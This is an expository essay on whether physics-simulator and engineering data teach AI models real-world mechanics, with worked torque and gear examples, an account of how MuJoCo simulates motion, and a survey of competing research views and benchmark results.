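# Whether simulation and engineering data teach AI models real-world mechanics

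## What it means to know mechanics, and how models are trained

Mechanics is the part of physics that deals with forces, motion and balance. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about it mostly from text. Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text, also learn from pictures. Some researchers and companies now add data from physics simulators and engineering work, hoping that models will learn how forces and machines behave. A physics simulator is a program that computes how a described scene moves by applying the laws of motion in small time steps. Engineering work produces drawings, 3D part models, stress and motion calculations, test results and design records.

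People disagree about whether simulation and engineering data teach models real-world mechanics, partly because they mean different things by "understands mechanics." They may mean that a model can predict which way a stack of blocks will fall, pass a physics exam, or design a part that holds up in use. Success at one of these is weak evidence that the model can do the others.

### Force, torque and mechanism

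A force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons. Gravity pulls on each kilogram near the Earth's surface with a force of about 9.8 newtons. Torque is the turning effect of a force, equal to the force times its perpendicular distance from the pivot.

A 30 kg child sits 2 m from the pivot of a seesaw, and a 20 kg child sits 3 m away on the other side. Each child's torque is their weight times their distance from the pivot. Gravity multiplies both sides equally, so it is enough to compare mass times distance. Both 30 × 2 and 20 × 3 equal 60, so the seesaw balances. If the lighter child slides in to 2.5 m, the comparison becomes 60 against 50, and the heavier child goes down. A person who looks only at weight gets the second case right and the first one wrong. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it gives right answers to some questions without the physics they are meant to require. Shortcuts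 cause most of the difficulty in judging what a model has learned.

A mechanism is a set of connected parts, such as gears, pulleys or levers, that transmit and change motion and force. When a gear with 12 teeth drives a gear with 36, the teeth mesh one for one, so a full turn of the small gear moves the large one by 12 teeth, or a third of a turn. Both rims move in the same direction where they touch, but that point lies on opposite sides of the two centres, so the gears turn in opposite directions. The force between the teeth is the same for both gears but acts three times as far from the centre of the large one. Without friction, the large gear therefore delivers three times the torque at a third of the speed. Adding a 20-tooth gear between the two makes the large gear turn in the same direction as the small one but leaves the speed ratio at a third, because 12/20 × 20/36 = 12/36.

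Pulleys make the same trade of distance for force. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) defines a pulley system's mechanical advantage as the distance the rope is pulled divided by the distance the load moves. With an advantage of 2 and no friction, a person can lift the load with half the force but must pull the rope twice as far as the load rises. Some pulleys only redirect the rope, so working out the advantage requires tracing how the parts connect, not just counting pulleys.

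### Intuitive physics, textbook problems and engineering judgement

A loaded shelf bracket shows how differently people can know the same piece of mechanics. One screw near the top holds an L-shaped steel bracket to a wall, and the bracket's lower end presses against the wall 12 cm below the screw. The shelf carries 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kg, centred 15 cm out from the wall.

Most adults can see that a heavy pot at the front of a shelf is riskier than the same pot at the back. Judging quickly what objects will do, without calculation, is called intuitive physics. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the expectations that objects continue to exist when out of sight, that solid things do not pass through each other, and that unsupported things fall.

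A physics student can calculate the force on the screw. The load exerts a torque of 200 × 0.15 = 30 newton-metres about the bracket's lower end. The screw is 0.12 m from that end, so it must pull with 30 / 0.12 = 250 newtons to balance the torque. If the same load is moved out to 0.30 m, the pull doubles to 500 newtons. This is textbook problem solving, in which the student is given the quantities, picks the law and works out the answer.

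To know whether the shelf will stay up, someone has to go beyond the glance and the calculation and ask what the wall is made of, whether the screw has reached timber or only plasterboard, how the bracket is likely to fail, and what happens when a visitor leans on the shelf. They also have to consider cost and whether the workshop can bend steel of that thickness. A joiner with thirty years' experience may get all of this right without ever having computed a torque, while a student with full marks in statics (the mechanics of things at rest) may screw the bracket into bare plasterboard. From here on, "engineering judgement" means the ability to make a part or machine work under conditions that nobody has written down in advance.

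Research on students supports distinguishing between these abilities. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics, but they still showed many of the well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved hardly correlated with their conceptual understanding. The counts are self-reported, and nearly all the students had practiced a great deal, so the study doesn't show what effect the first hundred problems have. But it gives reason to doubt that a high score on standard problems indicates conceptual understanding.

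Textbook problems also differ widely from workshop problems. In *Characterization of Problem Types in a Statics Textbook*, Douglas, Goetz and colleagues sorted all 853 problems in a common statics textbook by how much they leave open. In 845 of them, the student applies a procedure that the problem states or makes obvious. Four were story problems, four asked for the application of rules, and none called for a diagnosis or a design. Douglas and colleagues point out that this was one book for an early course, but they also show that a design problem can require only the knowledge of a statics class, such as designing a truss bridge to carry one fully loaded tractor-trailer with no member bearing more than 350 kilonewtons.

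Practising engineers describe a different sort of work. From their accounts, Jonassen, Strobel and Lee concluded in *Everyday Problem Solving in Engineering* (2005) that workplace problems have conflicting goals, non-engineering constraints and non-engineering standards of success. These problems contain smaller, well-defined ones, such as calculating the torque on the bracket. Textbook skill is therefore useful to an engineer, and sometimes indispensable, but someone must first identify the textbook problem within the larger one.

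### How people work out what a mechanism will do

People reason about gears and pulleys using both intuitive physics and learned rules. *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews evidence that people often simulate a mechanism in their heads, one part at a time. In Hegarty's pulley experiments, people looked at a diagram of a rope running over several pulleys and said how one of the pulleys would move when someone pulled the free end. They answered fastest for the upper pulley, which was nearest the pull, more slowly for the middle one, and slowest for the lower one. If they had pictured the whole system moving at once, they should have taken about the same time for each pulley. They also looked at the pulley in question and the parts before it in the causal chain, but not at the parts after it.

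The psychologists Schwartz and Black found similar results with gears. When people judged whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on its neighbour, their response time grew in proportion to the angle the gears had to turn, as it would if they were rotating the gears mentally. But people don't always rely on simulation. When working through chains of gears, they at first imagined each gear turning, then noticed that neighbours always turn opposite ways, and from then on applied that rule instead. Hegarty therefore calls mechanical reasoning a hybrid, and *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning* (Munoz Rubke, 2025) likewise describes a composite skill in which people use beliefs and rules of thumb alongside mental simulation.

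Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. Schwartz asked people whether water would pour from a wide glass and a narrow one at the same angle of tilt. They did very badly when they relied on what they could put into words. Almost all of them got it right when they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until the water would have started to pour.

People also make consistent mistakes about motion. In experiments by the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, students drew the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Nothing pushes the ball sideways after it leaves, so it travels in a straight line. According to the Christian Science Monitor's news report *Naive physics*, 33 percent of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and 51 percent did for a spiral one. Asked why, some said the tube had given the ball a curving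 "momentum" that would wear off. McCloskey's article *Intuitive Physics* (Scientific American, 1983) compares such beliefs with a theory of motion held in the three centuries before Newton.

These errors depend on how the question is presented. According to Hegarty, people who cannot predict the ball's path can sometimes recognise the right one in an animation, though this has limits. This matters when comparing models with people, because a written question and an animation may draw on different knowledge in the same person. A right answer about gears may also come from either a simulation of the gears or a memorised rule, in both people and models. It is harder to tell which in a model, because there are no eye movements to record.

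### How a physics simulator works

A simulator starts from a list of bodies, each with a shape, a mass and a position, and a list of constraints that limit how the bodies can move relative to one another. A hinge, for example, lets a door turn about one line and prevents all other motion. The simulator then repeatedly adds up the forces, works out the accelerations, and advances the simulation by a small time step.

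MuJoCo, a simulator that roboticists use widely, is a good example because its documentation is unusually open about the details. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the manual, writes the equation of motion as

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $\dot{v}$ stands for the accelerations of all the joints and free bodies, and $M$ for their inertia, that is, how strongly they resist being accelerated. The term $c$ collects gravity and the effects of rotation, $\tau$ the forces from motors, springs and the like, and $f$ the forces that constraints and contacts exert, which $J^{T}$ converts into forces on the joints. The program finds $f$, solves for the accelerations $a = \dot{v}$, and in its simplest scheme updates velocity $v$ and position $q$ over a step of length $h$:

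$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}$$

The size of the time step affects how accurate a simulation is. A ball dropped from rest falls 4.9 m in one second. Simulating that second in ten steps gives 5.39 m, 10 percent too far, while a hundred steps give 4.95 m. According to the manual, the time step is perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust, because too large a step makes the simulation unstable and too small a step wastes computing time for no real gain in accuracy.

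MuJoCo's developers distinguish physics engines for robotics, which describe a machine by the positions of its joints, from engines for games, which often track every body separately and then force the joints to hold together. Tracking bodies separately is somewhat less accurate for elaborate mechanisms. MuJoCo uses the joint-based approach and also lets a user link one joint's motion to another's with a formula. A user could model the gear pair above with a single coefficient of minus one third and no teeth. This would give the right speeds and directions, but a language model trained on the output would learn nothing from it about how teeth wear or break.

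Contact is the hardest part to simulate. When two bodies touch, the program must compute the friction between them and the forces that keep them from passing through each other. For perfectly rigid bodies, the textbook law of friction sometimes has no well-defined solution. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so bodies can press into each other a little. Its developers describe their method and rival methods as different approximations to physical reality, and errors in the approximation can pass into any training data the simulator produces.

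Simulators appeal to people who train language models because of the data they record. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) use MuJoCo to build random scenes from fourteen kinds of body, including blocks, discs, pulleys, inclined planes and springs (but no gears). For each body they log position, velocity, acceleration, momentum, energy, and net force and torque at every moment. They also log the friction and pressure at each contact and the tension in each string. Text on the internet rarely includes such numbers. A video of a crate sliding down a ramp shows the crate's positions, but the viewer has to infer the forces.

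### What goes into a model, and how

Each of the five kinds of data would record different things about the shelf bracket. Text might explain torque, give fitting instructions or describe a shelf that fell down. Images show the bracket's shape and where the screw sits, and video adds the moment it tears loose. A simulator record gives the force at the screw for any load position someone tries, provided the wall has been described correctly. Engineering data would include the part drawing, the stress calculation, the result of loading a real bracket until it broke, and perhaps a note on why the designer moved the screw. Only engineering data regularly contains both the reasons for a choice and a measurement of how it turned out.

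The data reaches a model through one or more stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. Vision-language models also train on images paired with text. Pretraining includes no check against the physical world. The model is trained to predict both a correct explanation of gears and a confused forum post about them, and the correct explanation has more influence only to the extent that it is more common or fits better with the rest of the training data.

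Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce worked examples. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used simulated pictures of towers of two to four cubes, with one block out of place. In one task, the model had to give a whole number for how far to shift the top block so that it sat securely. For fine-tuning, they paired each picture with the best number, and the algorithm raised the probability of exactly that answer. The method is simple and efficient, but the model can learn any rule that links the pictures to the right numbers, including one that has nothing to do with balance.

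In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem several times without an example answer to copy, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the same tower task, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had the model make 16 attempts per picture. A shift that left the tower stable earned up to 20 points, with more points the closer the block came to the centre, and a shift that left it unstable earned zero or less. Prabhudesai and colleagues reward an answer to a written physics problem when it is within 5 percent of the value the simulator recorded. If the simulator recorded a block moving at 3 metres per second, any answer from 2.85 to 3.15 counts as correct.

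A common version of the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts earn 1 point and the rest earn nothing, the average is 0.25, and the adjusted scores are about +1.7 for the successful attempts and −0.6 for the failed ones. If all 16 fail, or all succeed, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training problems therefore have to be ones the model solves on some attempts but not on others.

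*PhysEvolve* (2026) describes a system that trains on paired runs of a simulated scene with one thing changed. The paper presents the fixed check as an improvement on reward models, which are trained networks that a model can learn to exploit. This is a real advantage, but where the check covers only the final number, a sound derivation gets the same reward as one that reaches the right number by luck, so a shortcut can pass here too.

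### The question

A model that has gone through such training will nearly always do better on the kind of problems it trained on. The more interesting question is whether the training transfers, meaning that the model also improves on tasks or scenes that differ from those used in training. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked whether a model trained on one block-tower task would improve at another that looks the same and follows the same physics, and they found no reliable transfer.

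A good score proves more when the test differs more from the training data. For a model trained on simulated gear pairs, a pair with 15 and 45 teeth is barely new. A photograph of a bicycle is much less familiar. Its chain connects two toothed wheels that turn the same way, so a model that had learned only that toothed wheels turn in opposite directions would get the direction wrong. A model can also score higher on torque problems just by making fewer multiplication errors, without understanding torque any better, so the fairest baseline is the same model after the same amount of training on something other than mechanics.

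The question is whether training on simulator records or engineering data makes a model better at mechanics in real situations unlike those in its training data, and by more than the same amount of other training would.

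## Four views on where mechanical competence comes from

Researchers who disagree about whether simulation and engineering data teach models real-world mechanics usually also disagree about where a model's grasp of mechanics comes from. Some think that text lacks it and that simulators can supply it. Others think a model picks up most of it from ordinary text and pictures, given enough of them. A third group doubts that a model can learn mechanics from what people have written, and wants models that learn from space and motion, or from acting. A fourth thinks a model doesn't need to know mechanics itself, because it can write a simulation and run it.

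Few people hold only one of these views. Paul Eremenko, a former Airbus chief technology officer whose company P-1 AI is building an AI engineer, draws on three of them in one podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*.

### Simulators and engineering data supply what text lacks

Prabhudesai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with checkable answers has made language models much better at long chains of reasoning, above all in mathematics, where the internet has many questions with known answers. Physics has far fewer. They say that less than 1 percent of the 800,000 question-and-answer pairs behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese laboratory released in early 2025, cover science and engineering topics. People can write more, but slowly, and someone has to check each answer. A simulator can generate as many problems as needed and compute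 the answers itself.

The shelf bracket shows what this buys. A web page might describe one shelf that fell down. A simulator can place the load at a thousand distances from the wall and log the pull on the screw each time. The pull follows

$$F = \frac{W d}{h}$$

where $W$ is the weight of the load, $d$ its distance from the wall and $h$ the height of the screw above the bracket's lower end. The same runs can yield a numerical question (with 200 newtons at 0.15 m, what is the pull?), a reverse question (if the pull is 400 newtons, how far out is the load?) and a symbolic question that asks for the formula. Prabhudesai and colleagues generate all three kinds from their own scenes. They don't expect a model to learn much from the raw log of a run, which is a long table of approximate values moving forward in time, while physics problems often require working backwards or in symbols.

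Another argument concerns events that never happened, and *PhysEvolve* makes it for models that watch video. Footage of a ball that bounces off a wall and misses a pit cannot show where the ball would have gone without the wall. A simulator can start the scene again from identical conditions with the wall taken out. If $S$ is the scene, $B$ the missing body and $\Phi$ the simulator, the two runs are

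$$\tau = \Phi(S), \qquad \tau_B = \Phi(S \setminus B)$$

and any difference between them comes from $B$. The model in training sees only a video of $\tau$ and has to answer a question about $\tau_B$, such as which wall to remove so that the ball lands in the pit. The model also writes the scenes, as short programs, but the simulator alone determines which scenes work and which answers are right. The model therefore shapes its own training problems without any control over the answers.

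Eremenko describes a worse shortage in engineering. To predict what would happen if the wing area of an Airbus A320 grew by 10 percent, he argues, a model should ideally have trained on millions of aircraft designs, but there have been perhaps a thousand since aviation began. Nobody outside the manufacturers has access to every design, and the manufacturers did not record them in a common format. His company therefore generates imaginary designs and calculates how each would perform. It samples densely around the designs that an industry has settled on and sparsely at the extremes, where a model can learn why nobody would want certain designs.

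The answers are exact only within the simulation, and Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that training on a simulator may build in assumptions that fail in the real world. An unlimited supply of problems may also have little variety. A million gear pairs with different numbers of teeth all illustrate the same gear-ratio rule, and a model could do well on them by learning the wording of the generated questions.

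They reply that the training carries over, because models that practised only on simulated problems also improved on human-written questions from the International Physics Olympiad. This is a good answer to the worry about wording, but a weaker one to the worry about assumptions, because Olympiad questions tend to idealise the world as simulators do, with rigid blocks and weightless strings. A model could improve on all of them without getting better at judging plasterboard. Eremenko doesn't claim that data alone is enough. He says that feeding a language model a million aircraft designs and their performance figures will not "magically" produce a good engineer.

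### Ordinary text and images already teach mechanics

People write about a world in which things fall and gears mesh, so their writing contains information about mechanics. When a forum user complains that a conveyor ran backwards after someone left out the middle gear, the post is evidence about gears, even if its author has no idea why it happened. A model that has to predict millions of such posts will do better with an internal representation of the gears than with a list of phrases. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, describing text as a projection of the world. Textbooks also state the laws of mechanics, and photographs and video show what writers leave out. If this view is right, simulator training mostly sharpens or draws out mechanical competence the model already has.

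If this view is right, models that nobody trained specially on physics should still represent physical quantities. Researchers can check this with a probe, a simple predictor fitted to a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) cites an early example by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the Llama-2 language models represent space and time linearly, so a weighted sum of activations is enough to estimate, for example, where a city lies. The models had learned geography from text, which is encouraging for this view, but the finding doesn't show that they learned about forces.

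Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, came closer to mechanics. They simulated three masses joined by springs and gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions as plain text, between 32 and 512 time steps of them. The model then had to continue the path of the third mass for another 32 steps, with the true positions of the other two supplied as it went along. Its forecasts improved as the history grew longer. Some of its activations also correlated with the system's total energy,

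$$E = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} m_i v_i^2 + \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2} k_j s_j^2$$

where the $m_i$ and $v_i$ are the masses and their velocities, and the $k_j$ and $s_j$ are the stiffness and stretch of the springs. The prompt contained no energies or velocities, so the model could not have copied this number from its input. The correlation grew with the length of the history, and Song and colleagues estimate that the activations most closely tied to energy also had more influence on the digits the model produced. They found no such pattern for activations tied to plain displacement.

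This is suggestive, but energy is hard to identify in a model's activations. Without friction, a spring system's total energy stays constant through a run and depends on how widely the masses swing. Across many runs, an activation that tracked only the width of the swings would therefore also correlate with energy.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the model needs those activations. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by overwriting activations in six language models. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, each made up of pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. In one pair, replacing a calm lake with ploughed earth changes the right answer from reflecting sunlight to absorbing it. For each task, they identified the 0.1 percent of neurons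 that mattered most, then overwrote those neurons' activations while the model worked on a different task. Overwriting neurons picked for one physical task cut accuracy on other physical tasks by 16.0 percent, compared with 4.1 percent on tasks from the other three areas. The models still wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

Shared vocabulary does not seem to explain the result. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 that had learned the relevant words but could not do the reasoning tasks, showed no such division between physical, social and formal reasoning. So general training apparently produces machinery that a model uses mainly for physical questions. This does not show that the machinery can balance torques. A model could learn many facts about materials, such as that ploughed earth absorbs light, and still get the seesaw wrong.

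Critics reply that a model can contain information without being able to use it. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues used a probe to read the stability of a block tower from a vision-language model's activations before they had trained the model on towers, but the model's answers were much less accurate than the probe's. They suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the image are enough to tell whether the tower is stable. If so, the probe detected a visual cue, and the model may not have represented stability.

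*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) tested whether models could learn unfamiliar physics from examples. The models saw scenes that break familiar physical laws and had to predict what would happen next under the same rules, which they did only weakly. When the examples contained video without text, accuracy fell further in all but four of the models, and the drop was greater for larger models. Much of the models' apparent reasoning about motion depended on the text.

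Someone who believes that models can learn mechanics from text can accept most of this. Knowledge learned from text should work best with text, and a model that fails to pick up an invented physics from a few clips may still have learned ordinary physics, which is all the physics an engineer needs. The finding does count against the stronger claim that these models have learned general laws of motion that they can adjust freely.

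### Passive data is not enough

The best-known argument against learning from text alone comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the relation between expressions and the intentions people can use them to convey, which are outside language. Understanding is the step from the expression to the intention. They argue that a system trained on text alone is given only the expressions, so it has nothing from which to learn the relation, and more text would not help.

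They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can neither build the device nor say what is wrong with it, because it has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with anything. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that used to follow similar messages. This kind of reply no longer works when the islander meets an angry bear and begs for a way to make a weapon out of some sticks. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller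 gave it a similar plea.

Current chatbots give usable advice about both bears and catapults, and Bender and Koller's octopus argument remains controversial enough that Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, offers materials for teaching it alongside the natural counter-arguments. In mechanics, the argument is much stronger about recognizing objects and their condition than about calculation. Suppose the catapult is a beam resting on a log, with a 1.5 kg coconut 2 m from the log and a stone 0.5 m away on the other side. If the beam's own weight is ignored, the stone must weigh more than 1.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 6 kg to lift the coconut. An octopus that had overheard a physics course could work this out without ever having seen a coconut, but it could not pick out the coconut on the beach by sight or notice that the log was rotten.

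Bender and Koller also accept that a system could conceivably learn some meaning if its training data connects the text to the world, for example through photographs. They say a model trained on Java programs could not learn to run them from the code alone. However, some public code includes unit tests, short checks that record what a program should output for a given input, and they accept that these provide partial grounding for a learner equipped to interpret them. A physics problem with a simulator's answer attached looks a lot like a unit test. By their own reasoning, then, their octopus thought experiment doesn't count against simulator training and may even support it, though the words would be tied to the simulator's world, which is not quite the real one.

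The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) likewise traces language models' mistakes in everyday physical reasoning to the limits of text. It lists remedies, including fine-tuning the models on text that spells out physical knowledge and connecting them to outside tools.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, wants a larger change. He argues for world models, which are internal representations of how a system works that can be used to predict what it will do. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he says a world model lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions." Someone about to lean on the shelf needs to know beforehand what will happen, but predicting the next word of a story about a shelf does not reliably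 require that knowledge.

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the video version, the model is trained to predict a compact description of a hidden part of a clip. Because it does not have to predict pixels, it can leave out the flutter of individual leaves and keep the regular parts of the motion. According to Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), LeCun's company released a layered version in October 2026 that raised the rate of successful plans in a simulated maze from 18 to 73 percent. The gain is large, but navigating a maze involves little mechanics.

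An experiment with V-JEPA 2, an earlier model of this family, gives better evidence for learning mechanics from video. When an object hangs at rest on a spring, the stretch is $mg/k$, where $m$ is the object's mass, $g$ the strength of gravity and $k$ the spring's stiffness, so the motion carries information about mass that a photograph of the object lacks. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports how well different features predict which of two unfamiliar objects is heavier, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Volume alone scored 0.761, features from a model that processes still images scored 0.819, and V-JEPA 2's features scored 0.905. Motion therefore improved the prediction, although appearance already accounted for most of the accuracy. V-JEPA 2 learned these features by watching video, so the result favours video over text and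 is evidence against the view that watching can never be enough.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, emphasizes space. In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), she and her team contrast language models, which learn the statistical structure of text, with world models, which learn the statistical structure of space and time. They distinguish three kinds of world model by output: renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce geometry and physical behaviour, and planners produce actions. Li considers the simulator the most important because both pictures and plans can be derived from it. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, she points out that a renderer's picture of a planned hospital wing can look splendid even if the building would not stand up. The obstacle is a shortage of data.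 World Labs says 3D scenes with materials and physical properties attached are orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and warns that AI-generated geometry can look right while its surfaces cut through each other or its scale is wrong, which invalidates any physics calculated from it.

The strictest version of this view comes from cognitive science. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues describe a long line of work claiming that people learn robust concepts by acting on their surroundings, and that children learn more by trying, and often failing, to predict the results of their own actions than by watching others. Bender and Koller cite evidence that children learn language by interacting with people who attend to the same thing as the child and name it. For example, Dutch children who choose to watch German television still don't learn German. A child playing alone with blocks lacks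 this social interaction but might still learn a good deal about balance.

Quite different things would satisfy these sceptics. Captioned photographs would partly meet Bender and Koller's objection. Li wants 3D scenes with physical properties, whether or not the model ever acts in them. LeCun wants a model that predicts what its actions will do, but accepts that it can learn much of what it needs from video. Only the claim from cognitive science requires the learner to act and see what happens. None of them has a reason to reject simulators as such, and Li puts simulators at the centre of her programme. They would object to Prabhudesai and colleagues turning the simulator's output back into written questions.

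The natural objection is that models without bodies already solve hard physics problems. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in the same ABC News report that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. That is true, but few people who ask a chatbot about a gearbox need it to handle objects. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University, who founded a world-model company, gives a partial reply to the objection in Science and Technology Daily. He says internet video can teach a model that cups don't float upwards, but the model needs records of real robots handling real objects to check whether a particular grip will slip or a given force will crack the glass. If he is right, how much interaction a model needs depends on how exact its predictions have to be.

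The one direct test so far also gave little support to the claim that models must act to learn mechanics. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found no clear advantage for models that learned block-building by trial and error over models that copied correct answers. A defender of the cognitive-science claim can fairly object that giving a number in response to a picture is a very limited form of acting, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues leave open whether longer sequences of actions would help.

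### A model can run a simulation instead of carrying one

Engineers use a program to calculate the stresses in a crane hook, and a language model that can write code could do the same. The laws of mechanics would then be in the simulator, where people can inspect and correct them, and the model would only need to translate the question into a scene to simulate and the result into an answer.

In 2022, Liu, Wei and colleagues at Google and Dartmouth College built a system called Mind's Eye, which showed that language models could use a physics simulator to answer questions about mechanics. Given a question such as one about two falling balls of different mass, one language model wrote code for the scene, the simulator MuJoCo ran it, and the system added the outcome to the prompt of a second language model, which answered the question. The questions were simple and the scenes came from a short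 list of types, so the work showed little more than that the approach could work.

More recent work gives a reason not to rely on a model's own sense of quantity, even when it has the relevant measurements. *PhysCaP* (2026), which describes a robot agent that acts by writing programs, tested how well vision-language models estimate the masses of five objects. The average error from an image alone was 151.5 grams. It was 193.0 grams after adding torque readings from the joints of the robot arm that lifted the object, 217.4 after adding the object's name instead, and 134.5 after adding both. The models made plausible guesses from appearance, but none of these additions, including the direct physical measurement, significantly improved their accuracy.

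Yet the measurement is easy to use. Suppose lifting an object adds 1.5 newton-metres of torque at a joint, and the object hangs 0.5 m from that joint, measured horizontally. The object's mass is then 1.5 / (9.8 × 0.5), or about 0.31 kg. A few lines of code can do this calculation correctly every time, so the PhysCaP agent calls a ready-made module that derives mass from the robot's sensors.

Eremenko's company applies the same reasoning to design. Its agent is meant to know what a human engineer would know about analysis programs: which ones exist, how to set up a problem for them and where each stops being valid. The company has no plans to replace those programs. Eremenko also says that some of the harder spatial reasoning will require physical world models that do not yet exist, so he partly agrees with LeCun and Li.

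Prabhudesai and colleagues tried having models write simulations but gave up because the models often failed to produce code that ran and got the physics right, and the simulator didn't support some phenomena. Later they asked a language-model agent to build three competition problems that their scene generator could not express. The agent succeeded on only one when it wrote directly in MuJoCo's format. They then had it use a simpler language they had designed, with parts such as "mass with fixed pulley" that connect only in sensible ways, and it succeeded on all three after minor corrections.

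The second result is encouraging for supporters of tool use because it suggests that much of the trouble came from an awkward format, and models keep getting better at coding. Three problems are too few to settle much, though, and the failures in MuJoCo's own format were partly failures of mechanics. The agent put things in the wrong place, chose the wrong joints or left parts out. A model has to know something about how a machine works before it can describe the machine to a simulator, and it needs to know more when nobody has prepared the parts for it. Running a simulation removes the need for mental calculation but not for engineering judgement. For the shelf, the simulator will reliably report 250 newtons on the screw, even if nobody has checked what is behind the plasterboard.

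### The factual questions on which the views part

Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of words such as "understand" and "meaning", which no experiment will settle. The rest is about facts that researchers can find out.

A model that predicts a motion correctly may have learned the law or only the pattern of the motions it has seen. The two lead to different predictions outside the range of the training data, for instance when objects move faster than any in the training set. Song and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who argue that a model trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks. Results like that count against the view that a model will learn mechanics from examples, whether from simulators, text or video, but they matter much less to people who rely on a program to apply the law.

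Training a model on one task may also fail to improve its performance on related tasks. A person who understands balance can judge whether a tower will fall and also straighten it. If a model needs separate training for each task, unlimited simulated problems are less useful than they seem, because someone has to foresee every task and build a problem generator for it.

The argument for simulator training also depends on models being able to apply what they learn from simulated scenes to real ones. A rendered block has clean edges and is seen from a fixed camera, while a photograph of a workshop has shadows, clutter and a gear half hidden behind a bracket. Written problems have a similar gap, since a person describing a fault may leave out the one length needed to diagnose it. If models can't make this transfer, Li and LeCun's case for learning from richer data becomes stronger.

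A model can answer a question about a picture wrongly because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly. If it says the last gear turns clockwise, it may have miscounted the gears, or counted them correctly and misapplied the rule, and these errors need different remedies. Asking the question again with the gears described in words helps distinguish them. In the PhysCaP experiment, the models received torque readings as numbers and still could not use them, so misperception does not explain that failure.

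Finally, a model may have learned the simulator rather than the world. In most scenes the difference is too small to notice, but MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, and a gear pair modelled only as a ratio never strips a tooth. A model that has learned such a simulator perfectly will repeat its mistakes, and so will a model that calls the simulator to answer questions. Finding these mistakes requires a physical test, such as loading a real bracket until it breaks and comparing the result with the prediction, because more simulation cannot reveal them.

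## What models without special physics training know about gears, pulleys and forces

To judge whether simulator training helps, we need to know how well models do without it. On published tests, ordinary models' scores range from no better than guessing to as good as college students' scores. Much of this spread comes from differences in the models' age and size, and some comes from differences between the tests.

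The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, so a commercial model may already have learned from some simulator output. In this section, "without special physics training" means only that the researchers who tested a model added no such training themselves.

### Simple mechanisms in a single picture

MechBench has 155 questions, each about one picture, on stability, pulleys, gears, levers, inertia and liquids. A pulley question might show two ways of hanging a weight and ask which makes it easier to lift. In *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the questions to nine college students and 26 vision-language models from the period of GPT-4o (released in 2024).

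The students did better than the models in all six areas. The gap was widest for pulleys, where the students got nearly 90 percent right and the models averaged about 50 percent. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Sun and colleagues told the students to skip unclear questions and rewrote any question that fewer than 80 percent of them could answer within 90 seconds.

Larger models did better overall but not on gears. Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.082 for all questions and 0.001 for gears, so the fitted accuracy on gears is about 55 percent at any model size. The researchers suggest that the design of these models may lack whatever lets people simulate a mechanism in their heads.

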